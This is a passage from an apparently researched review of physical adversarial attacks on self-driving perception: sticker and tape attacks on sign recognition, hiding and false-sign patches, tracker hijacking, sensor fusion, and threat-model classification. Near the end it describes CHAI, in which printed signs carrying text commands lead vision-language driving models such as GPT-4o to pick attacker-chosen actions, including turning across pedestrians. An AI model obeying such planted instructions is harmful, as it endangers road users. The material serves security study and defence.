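The 2019 paper *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier. The researchers computed changes to speed-limit signs without knowing how the car's classifier worked, printed the signs and drove past them. They report that the signs fooled the car consistently in real driving conditions.

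Researchers at the security company McAfee started with stickers computed to mislead their own sign classifier, which coped well with randomly placed stickers. They then tried the computed stickers on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, whose cameras used Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip. The cars read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The researchers removed stickers to find out when the attack would stop working, and found that one short strip of black tape on a digit was enough to make the car display 85 mph. In a demonstration, its cruise control began to accelerate.

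The tape attack needed no copy of the car's model and no calculation. The tape was visible, but many people who looked at the sign did not realise anyone had altered it. The test also suggests that a commercial system can be easier to fool than a laboratory model, because McAfee's own classifier had failed only when the sign had several carefully placed stickers.

The result applies to an old camera. According to McAfee, a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera did not appear to make the mistake, though McAfee tested it only briefly. Tesla's newest cars at the time no longer used Mobileye's technology and did not seem to recognise speed-limit signs at all. Mobileye told Fortune that autonomous vehicles would supplement sensing with other data, such as crowdsourced maps. A map could reveal an implausible speed limit, but the camera could still misread the sign.

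Keen Security Lab tested its road markings on a Tesla Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software 2018.6.1. Jing and colleagues report that the false lane they found through digital search also worked when they put real, unobtrusive markings on the ground.

Jing and colleagues attribute this to the network being too sensitive rather than bad at finding lanes. A lane detector has to recognise worn and partly covered lines, so developers have good reason to make it respond to faint traces, but this sensitivity also helps an attacker create a false lane. Making the network less sensitive would presumably cause it to miss more real lines.

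The software in this test dates from 2018. Tesla has since replaced the separate perception step with a large end-to-end network, so the result is poor evidence about a current Tesla. The EyeQ3 test is likewise poor evidence about newer Mobileye systems. But older cars can stay on the road for many years, and McAfee noted in its account that the vulnerable camera was still common among Teslas.

Nassi and colleagues fooled a Tesla's camera with projected images of phantom objects. Jing and colleagues point out that this attack works only in the dark and that a driver can easily notice the projection.

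### Four cars and ninety attempts

A test on one or two car models cannot show how common a weakness is. Wang and colleagues therefore tested the three hiding attacks on four cars from different manufacturers, model years 2023 and 2024, and presented the study at NDSS, a computer security conference, in 2025. They do not say which result belongs to which car, but name five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

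The attacker in this study had no access to the cars' models and computed the patches on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both. The researchers tested each of these five pairs of car and sign type with three attack methods and both surrogates, for a total of 30 combinations. They drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, in sunshine, starting about 50 metres away. An attack counted as successful if the car did not display the sign when it should have.

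Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in all three runs and the other 28 failed every time, a success rate of 6.7% (6 of 90 runs). In the original papers, the three methods succeeded against unfamiliar models in 51.6% of cases on average. Both successful combinations involved stop signs on the same car, which still recognised altered speed-limit signs. The FTE attack failed on all four cars, although its developers had reported success on an unnamed commercial vehicle.

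On the vulnerable car, the patches worked better than their developers' results suggested. The original papers reported transfer rates of 18.9% and 46.1% for the two successful methods, compared with three out of three on this car. A susceptible car can therefore be at high risk even when the average success rate across cars is low.

### Do cars remember signs?

Wang and colleagues think the hiding attacks failed so often partly because cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it. To test this, they parked each car, placed an unaltered sign in view for one to three seconds, removed it, and drove past the spot 20 to 60 seconds later. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there, even after a minute. These cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, whereas an ordinary object tracker typically drops an object within three seconds of last detecting it.

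Such a memory makes hiding a sign much harder, because one successful detection is enough to store it. The same memory helps an attacker who wants to create a sign, since a single false detection is stored too. Wang and colleagues express this by dividing the approach into m segments, each about as long as the distance the car covers while memorising a sign. If pᵢ is the attack's success rate in segment i, then

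chance of hiding the sign = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

chance of creating a sign = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ).

Suppose an attack has an independent 50% chance of success in each of five segments of a car's approach. Hiding a sign requires success in all five, which happens in only 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, of approaches, while creating a fake sign requires success in at least one, which happens in 96.9%. An average over single frames would be 50% in both cases.

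The formula gives much lower success rates for the earlier outdoor results. RP2 hid the stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but its estimated chance of hiding the sign for a whole approach is 6.6%. SIB falls from 87.1% to 45.1%, and FTE from 47.5% to 5.2%. Wang and colleagues also tested the three attacks on six detectors that the attacker did not know, where the average falls from 39.1% to 12.6%, fairly close to the 6.7% measured on the cars.

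The formula multiplies the success rates as if the segments were independent, but a patch that hides a sign at 20 metres is likely to hide it at 18 metres too. The formula therefore probably underestimates hiding attacks and overestimates attacks that create signs.

Sign memory also does not explain the differences between the cars. The one car without it resisted every attack on the stop sign, and the only car the attacks fooled had it. A simpler explanation for many of the failed attacks is that the patches did not transfer to the cars' detectors. Wang and colleagues call memory only a potential factor and leave the other causes open.

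The slow speed may have made hiding the sign harder than it would be in traffic. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the cars had several times as long to recognise the sign at least once. Three runs per combination is also a small sample, because an attack with a 50% chance of success would fail all three runs in one out of eight cases.

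Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They count all the cars sold by the five candidate brands, although they tested only one model from each of four brands. Different models from one brand can have different cameras and software, so "at least" seems too strong.

### Signs that are not there

If the explanation based on memory is right, creating false signs should work better against production cars than hiding real ones. Ma and colleagues tested false signs using 60-centimetre posters that resemble graffiti or advertising. They made the pictures with an image generator and adjusted them until YOLO v5 detected a stop sign or a 5 km/h speed limit sign. On two production cars from leading brands, the posters succeeded in 97% of cases across two sign types and several positions.

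In outdoor videos, the posters fooled YOLO v5 in 83.3% of frames. They also worked on other detectors, but not at every distance. YOLO v4 detected the false stop sign in all frames up to 10 metres, but in only 17% between 25 and 30 metres. Failing at some distances could defeat an attack that hides a sign, but it hardly matters for one that creates a sign, because once the car has stored the false sign, it may keep it even if the detector doesn't report it in later frames.

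Wang and colleagues' calculations are consistent with this. They estimated the chance that the hiding and creating versions of SIB would succeed over a whole approach. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the chance was 45.1% for hiding a stop sign and 87.6% for creating one. On unfamiliar detectors, it was 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for creating.

A poster that a detector reports as a sign counts as an attack only if people do not take it for a real sign, because otherwise the detector is making much the same judgement as a human. Ma and colleagues therefore steered their image generator away from features that people rely on, such as the word "STOP". In their user study, 68% of participants thought posters made with an earlier method were ordinary traffic signs.

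The result on production cars still needs independent confirmation. Two of the researchers, Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen, also worked on the study of the four cars. They know the problem well, but an outside team has more reason to look for mistakes in the setup.

### A patch that waits for a laser

A poster affects every susceptible car that passes, so somebody is more likely to notice it. Liu and colleagues designed L-HAWK to affect only one chosen car. The patch is meant to do nothing until laser light reaches that car's camera, where the rolling shutter turns the light into a coloured stripe across the image. A program computes the patch and the stripe together, so that the detector makes the intended mistake only when both are present.

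In the main driving test, researchers drove towards the patch at 5 km/h with an ordinary dashcam and ran the video through three public detectors. The attacker knew the detectors and owned the same camera model. Attacks that hid or created objects succeeded in 91.9% of frames on average, and without the laser the detectors behaved normally in 99.1% of frames. The 50-metre attack distance reported by Liu and colleagues is from the laser to the car, while the patch was only 1 to 15 metres from the camera.

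The 91.9% also depends on a generous measure. Each recording had about 300 frames, and Liu and colleagues counted only the 50 consecutive frames with the highest success rate. An attack that worked in those 50 frames and failed in the rest would score 100%. At 5 km/h, 50 frames cover 1.7 seconds and 2.3 metres of driving. When the best 150 frames are counted instead, the success rate stays at 98% for hiding an object but falls from 83% to 44% for creating one.

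Liu and colleagues also measured success over all usable frames at higher speeds. As the car's speed rose from 10 to 50 km/h, the success rate fell from 100% to 84% for hiding an object and from 85% to 52% for creating one. They attribute the decline to the difficulty of aiming the laser at a faster car. At 50 km/h, each rate is based on only 25 frames.

Hiding attacks did better here than attacks that create objects, the reverse of what Wang and colleagues found for whole approaches. One reason is that the laser stripe covers the red of a stop sign, which by itself helps hide the sign. The measure also does not account for sign memory. A car that had stored the stop sign before the laser reached its camera might keep it in memory.

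Patches computed on YOLO v3 or v5 transferred unevenly to Faster R-CNN. In the driving test, they hid the stop sign from it in every counted frame but never made it detect an object that wasn't there. Liu and colleagues did not attack a production car's own perception system, so the study shows that the principle works with a real camera but not how such a car would respond.

### Comparing the results

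*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a test of RP2, Eykholt and colleagues' method, in which two printed paper bars covered about 19% of a real 35 mph sign. The researchers photographed the sign from four distances and showed the pictures to four standard classifiers, which were right in 6 of 16 cases. The method therefore still works on some newer networks. But the greatest distance was 4.6 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in a third of a second, and the classifiers did not have to find the sign first, so the test repeats the early laboratory work rather than the tests on cars.

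| Test | Model or car | Attacker knowledge | Number of trials | Measure of success | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, SIB and FTE hide a stop sign (Wang and colleagues) | YOLO v2, v3 and v5 | White-box | Outdoor frames in six distance ranges | Sign missing from a frame | 47.5% to 87.1% |
| RP2, SIB and FTE hide a stop sign (Wang and colleagues) | Six other detectors | Black-box, with surrogates | Outdoor frames in six distance ranges | Sign missing from a frame | 39.1% on average |
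| RP2, SIB and FTE hide a sign (Wang and colleagues) | Four production cars, 2023 and 2024 | Black-box, with surrogates | 90 drives | Sign missing from the car's display | 6.7% |
| Poster creates a sign (Ma and colleagues) | YOLO v5 | White-box | Frames of outdoor videos, 0–30 m | False sign in a frame | 83.3% |
| Poster creates a sign (Ma and colleagues) | Two production cars | Black-box, with a surrogate | Two sign types, several positions | Car recognises the false sign | 97% |
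| Laser-triggered patch hides or creates an object (Liu and colleagues) | YOLO v3, v5 and Faster R-CNN with a dashcam | White-box | About 300 frames per recording | Success in the best 50 consecutive frames | 91.9% |
| Paper bars on a speed-limit sign (*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*) | Four classifiers | Black-box, with surrogates | 16 classifications | Wrong class | 62.5% |
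| Altered speed-limit sign (McAfee) | Two 2016 Teslas with EyeQ3 | Black-box | Repeated tests | 85 mph on the display | Fairly consistent |
| Road markings create a lane (Jing and colleagues) | Tesla Model S, software 2018.6.1 | Black-box, with access to outputs | Experiments on one car | Car detects a false lane | Demonstrated |

The success rates are hard to compare because the studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues' three results are the easiest to compare because they used the same attack methods. On average, the attacks succeeded in about 64% of frames when the attacker knew the detector, 39% of frames on unfamiliar detectors and 7% of drives on production cars. Both the target and the measure changed between the last two results, so the drop does not show that production detectors are six times harder to fool. The posters in Ma and colleagues' study did slightly better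 on cars than in the outdoor videos, where every frame in which the attack failed lowered the success rate.

None of these studies documents a malicious use of such a pattern on a public road. McAfee described its own work as "highly academic at this time". In Dark Reading's 2020 article *Researchers Fool Smart Car Camera with a 2-Inch Piece of Electrical Tape*, McAfee's head of research, Steve Povolny, played down the idea that attackers were likely to drive cars off the road. Weimerskirch said more recently that confirmed vehicle security incidents are mostly theft and chip tuning, which is consistent with Povolny's view. Real cases could still go unrecorded, because a driver who sees the wrong speed limit on the display would probably blame the car.

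## When does a wrong detection become a wrong manoeuvre?

A wrong speed limit on the display causes harm only if the driver or the cruise control acts on it. Similarly, failing to detect a pedestrian in one camera image endangers the pedestrian only if the error lasts longer than the tracker keeps undetected objects, no other sensor corrects it, and the planner then chooses the wrong path or speed. Most research on fooling detectors does not test whether the error changes how the vehicle drives, and the studies that do rely mainly on simulators.

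### What each error does to the car's motion

| Error | Likely manoeuvre | People at risk | What could still prevent harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed obstacle | The car keeps its speed or brakes too late | The person or vehicle in front, and the car's occupants | The tracker's memory, lidar or radar, an attentive driver |
| Invented obstacle | Sudden braking or swerving | The occupants and the traffic behind or alongside | The tracker's wait for several frames, sensors that find nothing there, a safe distance behind |
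| Wrong sign | Wrong speed, a missed stop or a needless stop | Cross traffic and pedestrians, or the traffic behind | A map, a stored earlier detection, an attentive driver |
| Displaced box | Braking for a parked car, or no braking for the car ahead | The traffic behind, or the people in both cars | Lidar or radar, if the car gives it enough weight |
| Late output | Braking or steering too late | Anyone in the car's path | A limit on processing time, a separate emergency brake |

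A car that brakes for an obstacle that isn't there can cause a rear-end collision. At 50 km/h, a car braking at 6 m/s² stops in about 16 metres. If the driver behind is travelling at the same speed and brakes just as hard, but takes one second to react, they need about 14 metres more and will hit the car in front if the gap is shorter than that.

A missed stop sign leads to a crash only if somebody is crossing. Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*, points out that a self-driving car would still detect cross traffic and brake for it. The car can do so only if its sensors see the cross traffic early enough, and a parked van or a hedge at the corner can block their view.

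When the output is late, the positions on the list may be right but out of date. The tracker attack mentioned earlier raised tracking time to 140 milliseconds on a small computer. At 50 km/h, a car moves just under 2 metres in that time. According to *SlowPerception*, attacks that slow only the detector do not delay the system enough to cause crashes. *SlowTrack* (2023) slows both the detector and the tracker and reports a crash rate of 95%. The attack also ruins tracking accuracy, which probably matters at least as much as the delay, since 2 metres of travel can hardly explain so many crashes. *SlowTrack* assumes full knowledge of the models and says it is unclear whether the attack would work in the physical world.

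### How a tracker absorbs missed frames

Two tracker settings determine how long a detection error must last to affect tracking. The tracker starts tracking an object after H consecutive frames with a detection, and drops it after R consecutive frames without one. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites a recommendation of 0.2 seconds for H and 2 seconds for R, which is 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second.

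Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 46 centimetres per frame, towards a pedestrian standing in its lane. The tracker already has the pedestrian on its list when, with the car 60 metres away, a patch on the pedestrian's clothing starts to hide them from the detector. The tracker keeps them on the list for another 60 frames, during which the car travels 28 metres, and drops them when the car is 32 metres away.

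Gentle braking at 3.4 m/s² would take 28 metres, so the tracker drops the pedestrian just before the car needs to start braking. If the patch had started to work at 55 metres, the car would already have been braking when the tracker dropped the pedestrian.

The car can still recover if the detector finds the pedestrian again in time. Braking hard at 6 m/s², it needs 16 metres to stop, and it travels nearly 3 metres more during the six frames the tracker needs before it reports the pedestrian again. Detections therefore have to resume while the car is still at least about 19 metres from the pedestrian. To prevent this, the attacker must cause 60 misses in a row and then prevent any run of six detections for about another second.

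A single detection during the first 60 frames restarts the count. If the patch hid the pedestrian in 98% of frames, and each frame were independent, the chance of 60 misses in a row would be 0.98⁶⁰, or 30%. If it hid the pedestrian in 90% of frames, the chance would be 0.2%. But some driving software requires far fewer consecutive misses. With an R of 6 frames, the patch that works 90% of the time has a 53% chance of success.

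A tracker with a long memory can also misplace objects. While the detector finds nothing, the tracker estimates the object's position from its last known speed, usually with a Kalman filter, which combines predicted and measured positions. If a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second stops just after the last detection, the tracker may place them 2.8 metres too far ahead after 2 seconds. The same mechanism can prolong a false position that an attacker causes.

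### Do hidden stop signs cause traffic violations?

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether attacks that fool a detector also make a complete driving system break a traffic rule. They used stop signs and counted a violation whenever the car crossed the stop line.

They first ran outdoor tests of RP2, SIB and FTE, the three attacks that Wang and others later tried on production cars. They printed the altered signs at full size and filmed them from the driving lane, at distances from 45 metres down to 4, to measure the detection rate in each of nine distance ranges.

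The tests then moved to a simulator, where the software randomly deleted correct detections of the stop sign at the rates measured outdoors. The remaining detections went to a tracker, a planner from Baidu's open-source driving system Apollo, and a speed controller from OpenPilot. The simulated car approached the sign at 25, 30 and 35 mph, ten times at each speed.

The attacks had an average success rate of about 45% against the detectors, but none of them caused a violation at any speed at which the car reliably stopped for an unaltered sign. The tracker always had the sign on its list before the car reached its minimum braking distance. At 30 mph, for example, the car needed about 15 metres to stop, and YOLO v3 still detected the sign in 90% of frames taken 15 to 20 metres from it under the SIB attack.

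The success rates also include distances at which the detector would have missed the sign anyway. Averaged over the nine ranges, YOLO v2 missed the sign in 71% of frames with RP2 applied and in 66% without it, so RP2 added only about 5 percentage points. The rate without RP2 was that high because YOLO v2 never found an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres.

### The vehicle properties that earlier attacks ignored

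Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to attack designs that consider the detector separately from the moving car. Earlier attacks ignored the car's braking distance. Hiding a sign helps the attacker only when the car is close enough to detect the unaltered sign but still far enough away to stop. A patch that also has to work at other distances usually works less well within this range.

The earlier attacks also assumed that the sign appears at every size equally often, but an approaching car records many more frames in which the sign is small. The sign's size s in pixels is L × f / D, where L is its real size, f the focal length in pixels and D the distance. At a constant speed, the number of frames at each size is therefore proportional to 1/s². With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 75 centimetres wide grows from 25 to 50 pixels as the car moves from 30 to 15 metres away, and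 from 50 to 100 pixels as it moves from 15 to 7.5 metres away. The first stretch is twice as long and the sign grows by half as many pixels, so it contains four times as many frames per pixel of growth.

They recomputed two of the attacks with both corrections and called the improved design SysAdv. The table shows how often the car crossed the stop line.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original patch | SysAdv |
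|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE on YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE on YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The attack is more dangerous at higher speeds because the car must start braking further from the sign, where the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide. *AdROD* (2026) also found, in a different simulation with a SysAdv patch, that when the detector had no defence, missed stops depended mainly on the car's speed and less on how often the car updated its perception.

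The car's settings also affect the outcome, so these results do not show that the original attacks are harmless. The braking distances in the main test correspond to hard braking of about 6 m/s². When Wang and colleagues limited braking to 3.4 m/s² at 35 mph, the original FTE patch caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. With hard braking, it caused none under any tracker settings they tried. At the gentler rate, the car needs about 36 metres to stop instead of 20, and the patch worked much better at long range.

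The original attacks were also more effective at hiding pedestrians. Without any redesign, a printed T-shirt pattern from 2020 led to collisions in about 47% of simulated runs. Depending on the detector, the collision rate was 0% to 20% at 25 mph and 60% to 100% at 35 mph. The SysAdv corrections raised the average to 82%. The paper's summary that earlier attacks have no effect on the whole system therefore applies only to stop signs under its main settings.

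The simulation may also underestimate the danger because it deletes detections independently in each frame. On a road, misses tend to come in runs, and long runs make a tracker drop an object. On the other hand, the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, and the researchers did not test a real driving system on a road.

### A false sign has to stay in view

In *Dynamic Deception*, researchers tried to make a simulated car stop for a sign that did not exist. They computed a patch that looks like a red flower but that a detector mistakes for a stop sign, and put it on pedestrians' T-shirts. The car stopped when they replaced a real sign with the patch, but it never stopped in ten runs with the patch on one pedestrian's shirt, because the pattern was too small.

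They then split the pattern between two pedestrians who lined up to form one larger image from the camera's viewpoint. This had no effect on the car while the pedestrians stood still. When the pedestrians walked alongside the car at about its speed, which kept the pattern in view for longer, the car stopped completely in up to half of the runs.

The attack is not very practical, because it needs a slow car and two people who keep their positions relative to its camera. But it suggests that a false detection has to last before it affects the driving. A much shorter false detection might be enough for a car that stores a sign after one brief detection, as three of the four production cars in the earlier tests did.

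### Moving an object instead of hiding it

Hiding an object requires a long run of missed detections. Jia and colleagues avoided this requirement with an attack they call tracker hijacking. It moves the box of a real object slightly to one side, so that the tracker still matches the box to the same object but calculates a false speed.

Suppose the car ahead is 1.8 metres wide and fills 100 pixels, and the tracker accepts a new box if its IoU with the expected one is at least 0.5. The attacker can then shift the box sideways by up to 33 pixels, or 0.6 metres. At 30 frames per second, a shift of that size in one frame corresponds to 18 metres per second. The Kalman filter will not add all of this to its velocity estimate, but if it adds even a tenth, the estimate will have the car drifting sideways at 1.8 metres per second. If the tracker then receives no matching box for 2 seconds, it will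 move the car's predicted position by 3.6 metres, about the width of a lane.

The attack can work in two directions:

- In a move-in attack, a parked car appears to pull into the lane, and the approaching car brakes.
- In a move-out attack, the car ahead appears to leave the lane, and the car behind may drive into it.

The false track can last for R frames after the attack, which is 2 seconds with the recommended setting. Once the detector finds the real object again, the tracker needs only H frames, or 0.2 seconds, to start a new track for it. After an attack ends, a phantom can therefore remain in the lane for much longer than a real car can stay untracked. To prolong a move-out attack, the attacker has to keep hiding the real car from the detector.

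Jia and colleagues tested their method on 20 driving videos and reported a success rate of nearly 100% when the attack affected three consecutive frames. Attacks that only hid the object for the same number of frames succeeded at most 25% of the time.

### ControlLoc and the earlier hijacking attack

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ControlLoc*, question whether the earlier attack could have moved the boxes. According to them, Jia and colleagues set the positions of the false boxes by hand in their evaluation instead of producing them with a patch. When Ma, Wang and colleagues rebuilt the patch method from the earlier paper's appendix, it succeeded in about 21% of digital tests and never in physical ones. A failed reproduction is not conclusive, but this criticism carries more weight because Qi Alfred Chen worked on both studies. The original figure of nearly 100% therefore probably measured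 a weakness in the tracker rather than the strength of a usable attack.

In the new attack, a program first finds the best area for the patch on the back of the target vehicle. It then computes the patch by alternating between two steps. One raises the score of the shifted box and suppresses the real ones, and the other corrects the shifted box's position and shape. The earlier method tried to do both at once, which failed because progress on one often undid progress on the other. The attacker needs full knowledge of the detector, but all they need to know about the tracker is how much overlap it requires.

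In digital tests on two collections of driving videos, Ma and colleagues combined four detectors with four trackers. The attack succeeded in 98.1% of cases and needed 2.8 frames on average. An attack counted as successful if the tracker could no longer match the real object to any existing track, so the success rate does not measure how the car would move.

The physical tests used a 32-inch monitor on the back of a car, showing an advertisement with four altered frames. One frame moved the car's bounding box and three hid the car from the detector. The pattern has to change, so a printed patch would not work. Videos were recorded from an approaching vehicle in 72 combinations of viewing angle, light and background, then run through Apollo's detector and tracker.

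The attack succeeded in 79% of the recordings, while the earlier hijacking attack succeeded in none. The success rate was 87% in cloudy weather, 77% in sunshine and 73% at night. Move-in attacks succeeded in 87% of cases and move-out attacks in 70.5%.

The paper transferred the measured shifts to Apollo in a simulator to find out how a car would respond. It gives two sets of results without explaining the difference. The abstract reports collisions in 72.5% of runs and unnecessary emergency stops in 96.3%, while the section on the experiment reports 72.1% and 82.9%. The rate of emergency stops is therefore uncertain by about 13 percentage points.

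Move-out attacks worked better at higher speeds, because a slow car might not reach the vehicle ahead before the effect wore off, but move-in attacks worked less well, because a fast car could pass the parked vehicle before its false track reached the lane.

Ma and colleagues did not test a commercial driving system, and they acknowledge that attacks on such systems have generally had limited effect. A monitor on the back of a car is also more conspicuous than a sticker, although some vehicles carry advertising screens. The 79% figure is good evidence that the method works through a real camera, but the evidence that it could cause a collision comes from simulation.

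False lidar data that makes objects appear displaced can cause similar manoeuvres. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) studied cars that share lidar data. In a simulator, false data caused unnecessary braking on 9 of 12 roads and slowed the car by 11.7 km/h on average, about half its speed, within a second. When the attack made a stopped vehicle appear to be outside the lane, the car braked late in 4 of 10 cases.

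### When other sensors correct the camera

Another sensor can correct a camera error only if it can detect the object and the software gives its result enough weight. Lidar can detect a pedestrian whom a patch has hidden from the camera detector, and it should show empty space where the detector reports a phantom object. It can also locate a car whose bounding box has been shifted.

Ma and colleagues tested how the weighting of camera and lidar affects the attack. In Apollo, which uses late fusion, the attack still succeeded in 76.8% of simulated runs when the camera was the main sensor, close to the 77.5% average reported in their section on the main simulations. With lidar as the main sensor, the system could often correct the error, but they give no figure for this. Adding a lidar therefore does little to prevent the attack if the software still gives the camera more weight.

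Early and mid fusion produce no separate lidar result to compare with the camera's. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) showed that a patch visible only to the camera can hide a vehicle from models that combine camera and lidar data, even though lidar normally contributes more to these models' accuracy. The network has learned to use both, so a strong false signal from the camera can apparently outweigh correct lidar data.

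A majority vote is one way to keep the sensors separate. Ismail describes Mobileye's example of a system deciding whether to brake. If the camera and radar agree, the system follows them, and if they disagree, it follows the lidar. An attacker who fools only the camera would be outvoted, as long as the other two sensors can measure the obstacle. The vote fails if the attacker also fools a second sensor, or if one of the others misses the obstacle without being attacked. A radar, for example, may have trouble telling a stationary car from a metal object at the roadside.

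Maps help mainly with signs, which lidar and radar can hardly read. Mobileye also told Ismail that its system gives less weight to a sign that seems new and that other cars have not obeyed. This could expose a false stop sign on a busy road. It helps less with signs that are in fact new, such as those at roadworks, and on quiet roads where few cars have passed. If an attacker hides a stop sign that is already on the map, the car can still stop for it, provided its designers let the map override the camera. The supplier is describing its own design, and the article contains no test results.

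### When the model reads the signs

A vision-language model can read text in the scene, so an attacker may be able to influence its decision without causing a false detection. For example, the model can recognise a pedestrian correctly but still decide to proceed after reading a sign with an instruction to do so.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this with signs that people can also read. The attack first uses a language model to suggest short commands and records them with their results. It then tries combinations of wording and colours on several images of the scene to find the best one. The attacker does not need the target model's weights, but must be able to query the model and know its developers' instructions.

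The driving test used DriveLM, a research system that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about images from six cameras to select an action such as braking or turning. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, the attack produced the action the attacker wanted in 81.8% of cases. On images not used to design the signs, the rate was 81.9%, compared with 2.1% without an attack. In one example with pedestrians on a crossing, the system selected braking without the sign, but selected a left turn across their path when the sign was in view. These figures are based on the model's answers to recorded images, not on tests with a moving car.

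The wording of the signs mattered more than their appearance. In a test limited to signs meant to make the car proceed, good wording in plain colours worked in 66% of cases, while poorly chosen wording in optimised colours worked in 58%. Combining good wording with optimised colours raised the rate to 84%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so people nearby might not understand the command.

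Another test used printed signs and a small robotic car whose path was blocked by another robot. Without a sign, GPT-4o gave the command to proceed rather than stop in 4.3% of the test photographs. This rose to 87.8% with a sign on the other robot and 92.5% with a sign beside the path. One of the model's explanations mentioned a possible collision but still treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed.

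InternVL, an openly available model, was harder to control than GPT-4o. On new driving images, the attack succeeded in 51% of cases, but the model also gave the attacker's chosen answer in 33% of cases without an attack. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o's better text recognition. If they are right, a better model may not be safer, because it may read the attacker's sign more reliably. They tested general-purpose models without extra training for driving, and GPT-4o is now several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence of how a current model that a carmaker has trained for its own vehicles would respond.

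CHAI tested research models and a small robotic car, not production vehicles. An unnamed source at a self-driving company told Ismail that no production car's behaviour depends solely on a vision-language model. Mobileye told him that the attack would matter only if a car relied on such a model alone for sensing and control. In a system like Waymo's, where a separate layer checks the planned path, the car could reject a command to drive into pedestrians. A collision check would help less if the sign sent the car the wrong way down an empty one-way street. To catch that error, the car would need a map or another source for the traffic rules, and software that gives that source priority over the sign.

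## Under which class does a vehicle threat analysis put this tampering?

A carmaker's engineers carry out a threat analysis to decide which attacks a car needs protection against. They list the assets, which are the data, functions and parts worth protecting, and sort the possible attacks on them into classes. One widely used scheme is STRIDE, which Microsoft developed for software. An attack's class depends largely on which asset the engineers are considering, so two competent teams can classify the same sticker on a stop sign differently.

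### One sticker, several classes

STRIDE is an acronym of its six classes. *Autonomous Driving Security*, by Hoque and Hasan, matches each class with the security property that such an attack damages. The examples in the table apply the scheme to image processing.

| Class | Property damaged | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | A device poses as the camera |
| Tampering | Integrity | An attacker changes pixels or weights |
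| Repudiation | Non-repudiability | Someone relabels training images and can deny it because there is no log |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An attacker copies the model |
| Denial of service | Availability | Thousands of false boxes delay the object list |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | An attacker gains the right to change files on the driving computer |

A sticker on a stop sign does not clearly belong to any of these classes. The camera records the altered sign correctly, the cable delivers the image unchanged, and the detector runs with its original weights. The attack counts as tampering if the asset is the detector's list of objects, which is now wrong, but not if the asset is the image data, whose integrity is intact. The attacker has also tampered with the sign itself, but the sign belongs to the road authority and may not be listed among the car's assets.

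A poster that a detector mistakes for a stop sign is closer to spoofing, because it imitates an official source of information. If a false obstacle keeps the car from moving, an engineer who treats the car's ability to drive as the asset could classify the attack as denial of service.

The choice of class matters because engineers often pick a defence to match it. For tampering, they usually use a digital signature or another integrity check. This would detect pixels altered on the camera link, but an image of a sign with a sticker on it would pass, since nobody changed the image after the camera took it. If an engineer classes the sticker as tampering and adds a signature, the analysis will list the threat as addressed even though the car is as vulnerable to the sticker as before.

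### How published analyses differ

Hoque and Hasan classify sign stickers as physical attacks, which they group separately from STRIDE. They argue that STRIDE assumes assets are physically protected, which is not true of a car on a public road. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (Wong Paz, Balan and colleagues, 2025) lists 42 threats to automated vehicles and classifies patterns that confuse a detector as tampering.

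| Attack | Hoque and Hasan | Wong Paz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker or pattern on a sign | Physical attack, outside STRIDE | Tampering |
| Altering the camera feed | Elevation of privilege | Tampering |
| Retraining a model to add a hidden behaviour, or poisoning its data | Tampering | Tampering |
| Finding out the model's architecture and weights | Information disclosure | No separate entry |
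| Blinding the camera with light | Denial of service | Tampering, as interference with the camera |

Some of the disagreement comes from giving a whole attack a single class. An attacker on the camera link first gains access they should not have, which is elevation of privilege, and then changes the pixels, which is tampering. Hoque and Hasan class the threat to the camera feed as elevation of privilege, while Wong Paz and colleagues class it as tampering. If the changed pixels produce so many boxes that the object list arrives late, the result is denial of service. The carmaker would see three places to stop the attack if analysts classed each step separately.

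In *Autonomous Vehicle Security*, Yousseef, Satam and colleagues (2024) allow several STRIDE classes for one point of attack. For altered software in a control unit with sensors, they use every class except elevation of privilege. They have no entry for a misleading pattern in the scene, and they acknowledge that STRIDE's broad classes can lack the depth needed for adversarial attacks on sensor data.

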